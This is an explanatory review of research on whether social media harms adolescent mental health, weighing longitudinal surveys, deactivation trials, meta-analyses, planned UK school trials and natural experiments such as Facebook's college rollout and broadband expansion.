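The most widely cited study of this kind is by Riehm and colleagues (2019), who followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 through three surveys about a year apart. They compared social media use in the second survey with mental health in the third, and adjusted for mental health in the first. According to After Babel, teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media were 60% more likely than non-users to later have problems such as depression and anxiety, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 131%. The U.S. Surgeon General cited the same study as evidence of a doubled risk of poor mental health more broadly. The design makes reverse causation less likely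 but doesn't exclude it, because a teenager who became depressed between the first and second surveys might then have used social media more.

Odgers has argued that studies following people over time mostly suggest that depression leads to social media use, rather than the reverse. After Babel reviewed the three studies she cited. In one, Puukko and colleagues (2020) followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents for six years and found that depression predicted slightly more social media use later, but social media use did not predict later depression. They asked only about activities such as chatting, posting and following friends, not about hours of use or watching strangers' videos. In another, Hancock and colleagues pooled studies that followed people over time, many of them adults, and found no significant effect in either direction.

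The third study supports Odgers most strongly. Heffer and colleagues (2019) surveyed 597 Canadian schoolchildren twice, a year apart, and found that depressed girls later used social media more, while heavier use did not predict later depression. Among boys, however, the estimated link from use to later depression was slightly larger than the girls' link from depression to later use, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The sample was too small to settle the direction for either sex.

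These criticisms are fair, but After Babel is less strict with studies that support its view. It concludes that three better studies, including Grund and Luciana (2025), found that social media use predicted later depression. By After Babel's own description, Grund and Luciana tested only whether troubled children later used more social media. They found no sign of that, which counts against Odgers' explanation but is not evidence that social media cause depression.

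### Comparing a teenager with herself

Even when use comes before depression, something else may explain both, as in the National Academies committee's example of the divorcing parents. Many researchers now try to deal with this by separating two kinds of effect. A between-person effect is a difference between teenagers who use social media a lot and those who use it little. A within-person effect is a change in one teenager when she uses it more than usual.

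Researchers usually use the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each teenager's usual levels of social media use and symptoms over the whole study, then subtracts them from her answers to show how far she was above or below her own normal each year. Researchers then test whether extra use in one year predicts extra symptoms the next, and whether extra symptoms predict extra use. Because each teenager is compared with herself, a shy temperament or an unhappy home cannot produce the result if it stays the same throughout the study, but a divorce partway through still could.

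Nagata and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 10,000 American children since they were nine or ten. According to After Babel, children who used social media more than they usually did had more depressive symptoms a year later, with standardized effects of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use. Grund and Luciana studied the same children and found that depression and anxiety at about nine did not predict time on social media at about 13.

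The largest of these studies reached the opposite conclusion with the same method. *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) analyzed yearly surveys of 25,629 adolescents in Greater Manchester from 2021 to 2023, starting when they were about 12 and a half. Girls who usually spent more time on social media usually had more symptoms (a correlation of 0.27), and the pattern was weaker in boys (0.12). But when a girl used social media more than usual one year, her symptoms were no worse the next. The data were consistent with an increase of at most 0.006 points, on a symptom scale from 0 to 2, for each extra hour a day. Symptoms did not predict later social media use either, so the results support neither Haidt's explanation nor Odgers'.

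Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* raises several objections. The main one is that the surveys were 12 months apart. A girl might feel worse in the spring from comparing herself with strangers, unfollow them in the summer and feel better by the autumn survey. The researchers also relied on self-reported hours and could not tell whether a teenager was watching dance videos or material promoting anorexia. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed harm over days or weeks. They mention a study that took measurements much more often, in which time on social media did not predict suicidal thoughts, but bad experiences there predicted them on the same day.

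The yearly gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the ABCD surveys were also a year apart and did show an effect. A more serious limitation seems to be that the method subtracts each teenager's usual level, which also removes any harm from using social media heavily all the time. A girl who spends six hours a day on Instagram at 12, 13 and 14 and is depressed throughout contributes nothing to the within-person result, though she is the kind of person Haidt and Rausch are worried about. Her case does count toward the correlation of 0.27, but that correlation also reflects every other reason why heavy users might be unhappy.

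Two of the Manchester researchers later wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Platformer is right that this goes beyond their data. The researchers measured what happened when individuals used social media somewhat more or less than usual while their friends kept using it, whereas a ban would change everyone's use at once, and for years.

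The two camps also use different standards for what counts as a large effect. After Babel calls the ABCD effects medium-sized, using a guideline based on results in other psychological studies. Cheng and colleagues used the same guideline for comparison, but regarded anything below 0.10 as probably not meaningful, because in large surveys even unrelated things tend to correlate at about that level. That is a good reason to distrust small correlations as evidence of cause, but it doesn't show that the harm is trivial if it is real. In the example of 1,000 teenagers, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that heavy users were nearly twice as likely to be depressed.

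### Whether younger teenagers are at more risk

Age may explain some of the disagreement. Orben and colleagues (2022) looked for the ages at which British adolescents were most sensitive to social media. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found use was linked to lower life satisfaction at ages 11 to 13 in girls and 14 to 15 in boys.

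Vijayakumar and colleagues found something similar in yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne up to 2022. They adjusted for the previous year's mood, sleep, bullying, parental support and social media use. Teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day were about 6 percentage points more likely to have many depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. For girls of 12 and 13, the difference was about 11 points, though the data were consistent with anything from 3 to 19. The results for anxiety and self-harm were much less clear. Nearly four fifths of the participants had missed at least one answer, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers.

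*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) compared social media use at age 11 or 12 with symptoms about two years later in some 2,300 London children. Of these, 14% had clinically significant depressive symptoms at the end. The odds were 1.7 times as high for children who had used social media for more than three hours a day as for those who had used it for half an hour or less. Moderate users had no clear increase in symptom severity. Poor sleep seemed to account for between a tenth and a third of the link, as the displacement theory would predict. But the researchers lost track of many of the original 6,590 children, and those who remained had used social media less than those who were lost.

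Age does not explain everything, because the Manchester children were also 12 or 13 at the start. An earlier British study, *The longitudinal impact of social media use on adolescent mental health* (Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn, 2022), gave a weaker result too. It followed 3,228 young people for two years from the age of 12 or 13. Those who had spent seven or more hours a day on social media scored almost four points higher on a 40-point scale of difficulties than those who had spent none, but the difference shrank when the researchers accounted for other factors.

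There is fairly good evidence that very heavy social media use at ages 11 to 13 comes before depression, but weaker evidence that it causes depression. Experiments in which people cut back on social media test this more directly.

### How early the surveys could have given a warning

Surveys taken at one point in time first gave a usable warning in November 2017, when the paper by Twenge and colleagues appeared online. Studies that followed teenagers over time first gave one in 2019, with Riehm's paper. The first indication that some ages were more sensitive came in 2022, and the ABCD Study's within-person results came in 2025. All of these findings came late, at least seven years after Instagram launched in 2010.

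Most of the delay was avoidable. Monitoring the Future has included a question about social networking sites since 2009. A sample of about 2,200 is usually enough to detect a correlation of 0.06, the size found among girls. In an average year, more than 5,000 girls answered both that question and the ones about depression. If the link was already as strong in 2009, anyone with the data could have found it in 2010. Such a weak correlation would still have justified asking better questions.

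The questions were poor. The highest answer in Monitoring the Future was "almost every day", so a girl who checked Facebook for ten minutes a day gave the same answer as one who spent six hours a day on it. The survey's organizers asked another group of students how many hours they spent on social media, but asked them only one question about well-being. In the final year of high school, one group of students answered the question about social networking sites and another answered the questions about depression.

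The CDC's survey had the opposite fault. It asked about hours of use, but its 2009 question combined games, computers and the internet. The CDC added Facebook to the list of examples in 2011, and smartphones and YouTube in 2013, but still did not ask about social media separately. If 20% of heavy users were depressed, compared with 10% of other students, a survey with about 200 heavy users would probably have shown the difference. The CDC was surveying about 15,000 students each time, so one more question in 2011 could have produced by 2012 the kind of result that Kelly and colleagues published in 2019.

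Britain already had suitable data. *The Longitudinal Impact of Social Media Use on UK Adolescents' Mental Health* (Plackett, Sheringham and Dykxhoorn, 2023), the full version of the study, used a household survey with records from 2009 onward, including hours spent on social media. Researchers could have made a first two-year comparison by about 2012, though with fewer children and probably few heavy users.

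A better survey, using methods that already existed, would have asked the same teenagers about their mood, their hours on each platform, their use after bedtime and what they did there, and then asked again within weeks as well as a year later. The answers could have helped companies and officials choose which users to study in a proper trial, though they would not have proved that social media caused depression. Someone would also have had to analyze them quickly. Shen and colleagues finished collecting their data in July 2018 but published this analysis in February 2026, when the 11-year-olds they had first questioned were in their early twenties.

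## Experiments that reduce social media use

In a deactivation study, unlike a survey, researchers control who uses social media less. They recruit people who already use a platform, ask about their mood, and randomly choose some to quit or cut down. A few weeks later, they ask everyone about their mood again. Because the choice is random, both groups in a large trial should contain about the same share of people who are shy, already depressed or going through a divorce. If the group that quit or cut down ends up happier, using the platform less is probably the reason.

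Researchers usually report the result in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose 10% of a group score badly enough to count as depressed, and the scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score improved by 0.2 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 7%. An improvement of 0.05 would lower it to about 9%.

### The main trials

Morten Tromholt ran one of the first widely reported trials as a graduate student in Copenhagen. He recruited 1,095 people through Facebook and asked a random group of them to stay off it for a week, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danish research*. In that group, 86% said they had managed it, and they ended the week happier and less lonely than those who kept using it. Tromholt published the results in 2016. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, later put the improvement at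 0.31 standard deviations. But people who volunteer for such a trial probably already want to use Facebook less, as Discover Magazine's *If You Want to Be Happy, Quit Facebook?* pointed out, and they may feel better because they expect to.

Melissa Hunt and colleagues (2018) at the University of Pennsylvania tested cutting down on social media instead of quitting. Their trial, described in Harvard Health's *Does social media make you lonely?*, had 143 undergraduates. Those who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less lonely and less depressed than the comparison group. Ferguson put this effect at 0.23. Students also became less anxious just from keeping track of their use, so taking part in a trial may itself change how people feel.

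For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), the economist Hunt Allcott and his co-workers recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the American elections of 2018. To avoid attracting people who already wanted to quit, they advertised $30 for a study of "internet browsing" and did not mention giving anything up. They then asked how much each user would want for leaving Facebook for four weeks, and about 1,670 would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to deactivate their accounts. Checks of their profile pages showed that over 90% complied.

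Quitting freed an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. But when the researchers asked about mood in daily text messages, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

The largest trials, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 presidential election. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, and the main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. Because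 some people went back early, the researchers scaled up the results to estimate the effect of staying off completely.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, which fits the worry about young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Several Meta employees were co-authors, though the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

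The Instagram trial reduced social media use very little. People in the comparison group spent about 25 minutes a day on the Instagram app, out of about two hours on all social media apps. Those who quit spent the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. The trial's small result is therefore weak evidence about a girl who spends five hours a day on social media. However, people who used the platforms more than the median did not gain significantly more from quitting, although they should have if the harm simply grew with hours of use.

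Allcott and colleagues also compared their results with the national trend. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, and the effect of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large in that age group. This does not mean that Instagram caused 17% of the trend, because one person leaving one app for five extra weeks is different from a whole generation joining it over 15 years.

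These trials also cast doubt on the surveys. When the researchers analyzed their 2020 data as if there had been no experiment, their estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the wrong sign. This happened even when they compared each person with herself over time, which is a reason to be cautious about both the Manchester and ABCD results.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In 2024 Ferguson published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 27 experiments, giving more weight to the larger ones. It found that reducing social media use led to an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the range included zero, he concluded that the experiments undermined Haidt's and Twenge's causal claims. However, failing to rule out zero does not show that the effect is zero. His average was almost the same as the 0.09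 from the 2018 Facebook trial, and his data were also consistent with a benefit of nearly 0.2.

David Stein reviewed Ferguson's data for After Babel in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. The experiment that counted most in favor of social media had compared half an hour of using it with half an hour alone in a room doing nothing. When Stein replaced that score, the average rose to 0.106 and became barely statistically significant. When he also corrected another score and three sample sizes, and removed two studies that broke Ferguson's own rules, it rose to 0.146. Ferguson acknowledged some errors, including wrong sample sizes.

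The critics also objected to which experiments Ferguson had combined. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) dropped seven experiments that had not asked anyone to cut down in daily life, such as tests of short sessions on social media, and divided the rest by length. People felt worse in trials of less than a week and better in longer ones. Haidt and Rausch attribute this to withdrawal, saying that heavy users feel irritable and restless when they first stop.

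Withdrawal is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The statistician Jané complained in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* that a model relating trial length to benefit had no margin of error and seemed to give small trials as much weight as large ones. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found an average improvement of 0.17, with no consistent relationship between a trial's length and its result.

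The average effect also depends on which outcomes are included. Stein found a much larger average when he used only the 11 of Ferguson's studies that measured depression or anxiety, but he warned that this was weak evidence because Ferguson had mixed those measures with others, such as loneliness. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled only symptoms of depression and also found a larger effect.

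| Analysis | What it pooled | Average improvement | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 experiments, any mental health or well-being outcome | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| After Babel | The same data with errors corrected | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| After Babel | The 11 that measured depression or anxiety | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.40 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Trials shorter than a week | −0.18 | |
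| Thrul and colleagues | Trials of a week or longer | 0.16 | |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, any well-being outcome | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| May and colleagues | 10 trials, depression only | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.41 |

Researchers can estimate different effects from the same trial. Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues (2022) asked people to leave all social media for a week. Ferguson put the effect at 0.80, while Allcott's team put it at 0.47. Jané noted in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* that an average can also hide real differences between trials, because social media might do harm in some and good in others. May and colleagues estimated that nearly half of the variation between their trials was real rather than due to chance.

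The trials suggest that adults who cut back for a few weeks feel slightly better on average, though the size of the benefit is less certain. Effects in the large trials range from 0.04 to 0.09, while those in the smaller trials average about twice that or more. People in many of the smaller trials gave up several platforms at once, which might well help more than giving up only Facebook. Small trials with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

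Researchers describe the same results very differently. Burnell and colleagues called the results of their meta-analysis "only weak support" for restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch cite the same meta-analysis, whose effect sizes they report as 0.19 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety, and conclude that cutting back improves adolescent mental health. But the participants in all 32 articles were college students or other adults, with an average age of 23.

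### What these trials leave out

The most serious gap in these experiments is the lack of teenagers. Orben, who is now running a trial of her own, said in 2026 that she knew of no high-quality study in which researchers had substantially cut social media use among healthy under-18s. The closest trial Haidt and Rausch describe involved 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25. Those who cut down to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better. That is encouraging for distressed people of that age, but the effect may differ for a 13-year-old. She may benefit more because she is more sensitive to her peers, or lose more because she depends on the app for contact with them.

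People in these trials also know whether they have quit, because there is no placebo for quitting. Someone who has read that social media are bad for her may report feeling better because she thinks she should, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit of quitting. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* tried to deal with this by giving the comparison group a different activity to take up, instead of telling them to carry on as usual.

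Other problems would hide a benefit of quitting. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, give the example of Duolingo, a language-learning app. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would still speak the language just as well, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. In the same way, a girl who became depressed over three years on Instagram may still be depressed six weeks after she leaves. Smokers who have just quit are irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look good for them.

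These trials also leave everyone else on social media. A girl who quits Snapchat alone may feel left out because her friends still make their weekend plans there, but if her whole class quit, they would have to plan some other way. Haidt and Rausch report a study of this among American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When they were asked about quitting along with most of the other students on campus, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for everyone to leave together.

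So students stay on TikTok partly to avoid being the only one who isn't there. A person who quits alone for a trial is left out in this way, so the trial may understate the benefit of everyone quitting. But Bursztyn's team measured what students wanted, not how they felt after a month without the apps, and students could be wrong about what would make them happier.

Effects that pass between people can be larger than the direct ones. In a randomized experiment during the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed users a message about which of their friends had voted. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this led to about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 among their friends. Nobody knows whether mood spreads similarly when a whole school cuts back on social media, or whether that would make the students feel better or worse.

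### Trials under way

Orben and Dan Lewer, a public health doctor in Bradford, designed the IRL Trial (for "in real life") to fill several of these gaps. It will involve about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in ten Bradford schools, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. For six weeks, an app will limit one group to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9pm to 7am. These pupils can still use messaging apps such as WhatsApp, because many families rely on them. The comparison group will install the same app without the limits.

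The researchers will randomize whole year groups, so that most of a pupil's classmates face the same limits. This should make pupils less likely to be the only one to quit. Born in Bradford's *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (2026) describes workshops in which teenagers worried about being left out if some of their year got access before others. The main outcome is anxiety, and depression is a secondary outcome. Enrollment was due to open in September 2026, and the researchers expect results by mid-2027. Six weeks is still short, and a pupil can open TikTok on a laptop, but the trial will provide much better evidence about teenagers than any of the finished trials.

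Another British trial aimed to enroll 14,000 pupils in early November 2025 and ran until February 2026. The Behavioural Insights Team randomly chose which schools would encourage pupils to use NOMO, an app that rewards them for spending less time on social media. The trial mainly tests whether the app reduces use, according to its registration, ISRCTN's *NOMO app and teenage social media use* (2025). It includes only one question about life satisfaction and one about sleep quality, so it may not reveal much about depression.

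The UK government ran its own pilot in May 2026. *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes interviews with 309 families before and after a month of restrictions. Some teenagers were limited to 15 minutes a day on each app, some had a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and some removed the apps. Many reported better sleep and concentration, though some felt cut off from their friends. Only 32 of 75 families kept fully to the 15-minute limit, compared with 53 of 81 for the curfew.

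In the pilot, 78 of the families carried on as usual, although Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, said it had no control group. The researchers let families choose their group, so those who removed the apps may have differed from the start, and nobody measured sleep or mood objectively. Woodward was right that the pilot could test only whether families can live with such restrictions. On June 15, before the interviews had finished, the government announced a ban for under-16s.

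### How large a trial would have to be, and who could have run one by 2010

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. With n people in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To meet both targets, the true effect d has to be about 2.8 times that error (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) gives n = 15.7/d², which researchers round to 16/d².

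A trial therefore needs 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2, 1,600 for 0.1 and 6,400 for 0.05. It needs fewer if researchers also measure everyone's mood at the start. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the number needed. To detect an effect in girls alone, the trial needs that many girls in each group.

Most of the published trials were far too small by this standard. The articles that Burnell and colleagues pooled averaged 173 people, or about 87 per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.43. If the true effect were 0.1, a trial that size would reach statistical significance only if chance raised its estimate to about 0.3. Small trials that report a clear benefit are therefore likely to exaggerate it.

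The IRL Trial's ability to detect an effect depends on the number of year groups as well as the number of pupils, because children in the same year share teachers and friends. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) gives a target of 4,500 pupils in 30 to 36 year groups. If pupils were randomized individually, that many would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations. But if 1% of the variation in anxiety were between year groups, 4,500 pupils would provide only as much information as about 2,000 independent ones, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect would be about 0.13. It could therefore miss an effect as small as those in the 2020 trials.

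Any university could have run Tromholt's trial by 2010. It required only a questionnaire, random assignment and volunteers from Facebook, which had 500 million users by July of that year. With 800 volunteers, a trial could have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

A trial in 2010 would have needed 3,200 people to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Paying half of them $102 to quit Facebook, as Allcott's team did, would have cost about $163,000. A public funder such as the National Institutes of Health could have afforded that. With parents' consent, the same funder could also have paid for a trial in which randomly chosen school year groups gave up Facebook for a month. Researchers could not have tested Instagram, which launched only that October, or put a blocking app on every pupil's phone, since most teenagers did not yet have smartphones.

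Facebook could have run the 12,800-person trial needed to detect an effect of 0.05 more easily than anyone else. In 2020, within two weeks of sending out invitations, Meta found more than 43,000 Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts. The company could already randomize users on a huge scale in 2010, when its voting experiment measured votes but not mood. Meta ran its own one-week deactivation study, Project Mercury, in 2020 but did not publish it.

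The result of a 2010 trial could have gone out of date within a few years, as the Pittsburgh findings on the internet did, so researchers would have had to repeat the trial as Facebook changed.

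## Natural experiments and population statistics

Trials that pay individuals to quit social media cannot show what would happen if everyone left at once. A natural experiment sometimes can, because researchers compare whole communities or groups that got a product or rule at different times for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Facebook's spread through American colleges gave researchers one of the best opportunities for such a comparison.

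### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then added other colleges in batches. Students could join only with an email address from one of these colleges. By September 2005 about 85% of students at those colleges had a profile, and a year later Facebook opened to the public.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when 775 colleges got access to Facebook, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which listed the newest colleges. The American College Health Association, which surveyed students about their health twice a year, matched these dates to its survey responses and removed anything that would identify a college. This gave the economists more than 430,000 responses from spring 2000 to spring 2008. They combined the questions about depression, anxiety, eating disorders, suicide attempts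 and treatment into one index of poor mental health.

Their method takes two subtractions. Suppose 20% of the students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 25% a year later. A bad job market might explain the five-point rise. At a second college, which doesn't have Facebook yet, the share rises from 16% to 19% over the same year. Subtracting that three-point rise from the first college's leaves two points, which the economists would attribute to Facebook. Looking at changes within each college removes lasting differences between them, and subtracting the second college's change removes anything that affected students everywhere. The answer is right only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

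Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived (uncertainty range about 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27%, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Depression and anxiety increased most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

The harm was greater among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or were not in a fraternity or sorority. This fits the theory of social comparison, since these students were the most likely to see pictures of parties they had missed. Facebook's arrival also changed what students believed about how much their classmates drank. At the time Facebook had profiles and friend lists but no like button, and for most of the rollout no feed. If the result is right, social media could do some harm without those features, though the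 study can't show how much harm they added later.

The estimate includes students who never joined Facebook but whose friends did. Haidt and Rausch think such group effects could be much larger than the effects on individuals. Braghieri and colleagues found an effect on severe depression of 0.07 standard deviations. They compare this with 0.09 for feeling depressed in the 2018 trial that paid people to quit Facebook individually. The similar sizes are a little evidence against large group effects, but the studies differ in period, age group and method.

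### The objection about elite colleges

Facebook began with elite universities and, as Dean Eckles (2023) explains in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, tended to launch wherever it heard of a possible competitor, so its choice of colleges was not random. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, points out that students at the earliest colleges had worse mental health than students at the last ones even before Facebook existed. The gap was about as large as the effect that the economists attribute to Facebook.

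This makes parallel trends harder to believe. In the example, the two colleges started at 20% and 16%. If a bad job market raised depression by a quarter at both, the rates would rise to 25% and 20%. Subtracting one rise from the other would then show a one-point effect of Facebook, even though it had none.

The economists divided the colleges into four groups by the semester in which they got Facebook. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. The result therefore depends on comparing students at places like Harvard and Duke with students at community colleges.

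Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had Facebook the longest, so leaving it out would lower the estimate if the harm builds up over time. They had also found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived. When they allowed each group its own steady trend, the estimate was still 0.077. They also compared students at the same college who had spent different lengths of time with Facebook because they enrolled at different times. This comparison doesn't require elite and community colleges to be alike. Longer exposure still went with worse mental health.

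Eckles had not assessed that last analysis, and he called the general approach promising. His objection makes the estimate of 0.085 much less certain, but 0.059 is not far below it, and any estimate becomes less precise when researchers drop a group. The study is fairly good evidence that early Facebook made college students slightly more depressed.

### How early someone could have found this

Braghieri and colleagues published their result in 2022, but the latest survey they used was from spring 2008. The most useful comparisons, between colleges with Facebook and colleges still waiting for it, came from 2004 and 2005, because nearly all colleges had access by the end of 2005. Facebook had the launch dates and the American College Health Association had the survey answers, so together they could have done the analysis by 2009, before Instagram existed.

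The statistical methods of 2009 would probably have been good enough to detect the harm, since the study's main estimate of 0.085 came from the older method. Eckles quotes the economist Scott Cunningham, who thought that anyone who had done the study five years earlier would have found nothing. The standard method at the time partly compared colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that already had it, which hides harm that grows over time. But Cunningham was discussing a graph of the effect semester by semester, not the main estimate.

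In 2009 this result would have been a warning, and it would have justified asking about Facebook in surveys of younger teenagers and running a proper trial. Nobody could have assumed that 13-year-olds would react like college students, and the objection about elite colleges would have applied then too. Facebook could have avoided that objection by drawing lots among similar colleges to decide which to admit first, though a start-up racing its competitors had little reason to do so.

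### The spread of fast internet

Other economists have studied the arrival of broadband. Telephone companies could supply it more cheaply near equipment they had installed long before for voice calls, so similar towns sometimes got it years apart. Researchers can therefore compare these towns without assuming that families who wanted broadband were otherwise like those who didn't.

*The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (Golin, 2022) used this approach with a long-running German survey. Broadband seemed to worsen the mental health of women, mainly those aged 17 to 30, but not of men. *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) used the CDC's surveys of high school students from 2009 to 2019. Where broadband access was one standard deviation higher, suicidal thoughts were 9.3% to 16.5% more common among adolescents,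 especially girls. These are relative increases, so a share of 20% would become about 22% to 23%.

People with fast internet may also read more about mental illness and become more likely to describe themselves as depressed. This problem affects hospital records less. Zejcirovic, Donati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Net?*, examined all mental disorders that Italian hospitals diagnosed from 2001 to 2013. Broadband raised these diagnoses by 0.08 standard deviations among people born between 1985 and 1995 but had no effect on those born between 1974 and 1984. Self-harm and compulsory admissions also rose, which greater awareness of mental illness is unlikely to explain.

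A Spanish study of later years, when teenagers had Instagram, used the uneven spread of fiber-optic lines between provinces from 2007 to 2019. One of its researchers summarizes the results in Spanish in *El acceso a la banda ancha y la creciente brecha de género* (Fernández Kranz, 2025). An increase of one standard deviation in fiber use, about 7 lines per 100 people, raised hospital diagnoses of mental and behavioral disorders by 4.2% among girls aged 15 to 19. Cases of self-harm and attempted suicide rose by 13.5%, and deaths from suicide or self-harm by 8.5%. The researchers found no significant effect on diagnoses among boys or people aged 20 to 24. In a separate survey, girls with fiber slept less and spent less time with friends and family.

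The size of the Spanish effect is very uncertain. The first version of the study, *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022), put the increase in girls' self-harm and suicide attempts at 112%, more than eight times the later figure. It also reported that between 2012 and 2019, hospital diagnoses of self-harm and attempted suicide rose fivefold among girls aged 15 to 19 and fourfold among boys. Fiber had no clear effect on boys, so something else must have caused most of their increase, and it may have caused much of the girls' increase too.

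Fast internet also brings games, films, pornography and news, so harm from broadband is not necessarily harm from social media. Haidt and Rausch assume that broadband affected mental health mainly by increasing time on social media, because photographs and videos had loaded very slowly before. But in an earlier version of the Italian study, Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022) say that few Italians used social media in the period they studied, and they conclude that other online activities can do harm as well. The Spanish study covers years when Instagram was in use, but Netflix and HBO also arrived in Spain in those years.

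The studies also disagree about how the harm happens. Churchill and Johnson found more cyberbullying among girls where broadband was more common, while the Spanish researchers found no increase in online bullying. Together, the studies are evidence that something about being online harmed some young people, especially girls, but they are much weaker evidence about social media in particular.

Broadband can also help people. Johnson and Persico (2024), in *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing*, found that between 2000 and 2008, when the share of a county's residents with broadband rose by 10%, suicides fell by about 1%. They attribute the improvement to a stronger local economy. The benefit was concentrated among people aged 25 to 64. This is compatible with the other American study, which Kathryn Johnson also worked on, because new jobs would help a 40-year-old more directly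 than a 14-year-old.

### Comparisons between countries

In 2023 Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook with survey measures of well-being in 72 countries, and found no sign that well-being generally fell as more people joined. Another of their studies, which PsyPost describes in *Internet use linked to higher well-being*, compared people with and without internet access or use in a sample of 2.4 million. They ran the analysis thousands of ways, and in the vast majority internet users reported feeling better. Among women aged 15 to 24, however, those who used the internet more rated their well-being in their communities lower.

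These comparisons count against the idea that Facebook or the internet makes most people miserable. They provide little evidence about teenage girls, who are a small part of any national average. People with internet access also tend to be richer than people without it, and a country where Facebook is spreading may be getting richer at the same time.

Haidt and Rausch cite international figures for teenagers alone. In the PISA school survey, 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. It rose significantly only in South Korea, where teenagers also had smartphones. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. A purely American cause could not explain these changes. Social media could explain them, but so could anything else that changed in many countries at about the same time.

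### When the rise became visible

SAMHSA's estimate of the share of American teenagers who had major depressive episodes stayed near 8% until 2011, then rose to about 9% in 2012 and nearly 11% in 2013. SAMHSA usually publishes its results the following September, so the rise was visible by autumn 2014. A careful reader might have dismissed the first increase as noise, but the second made that harder.

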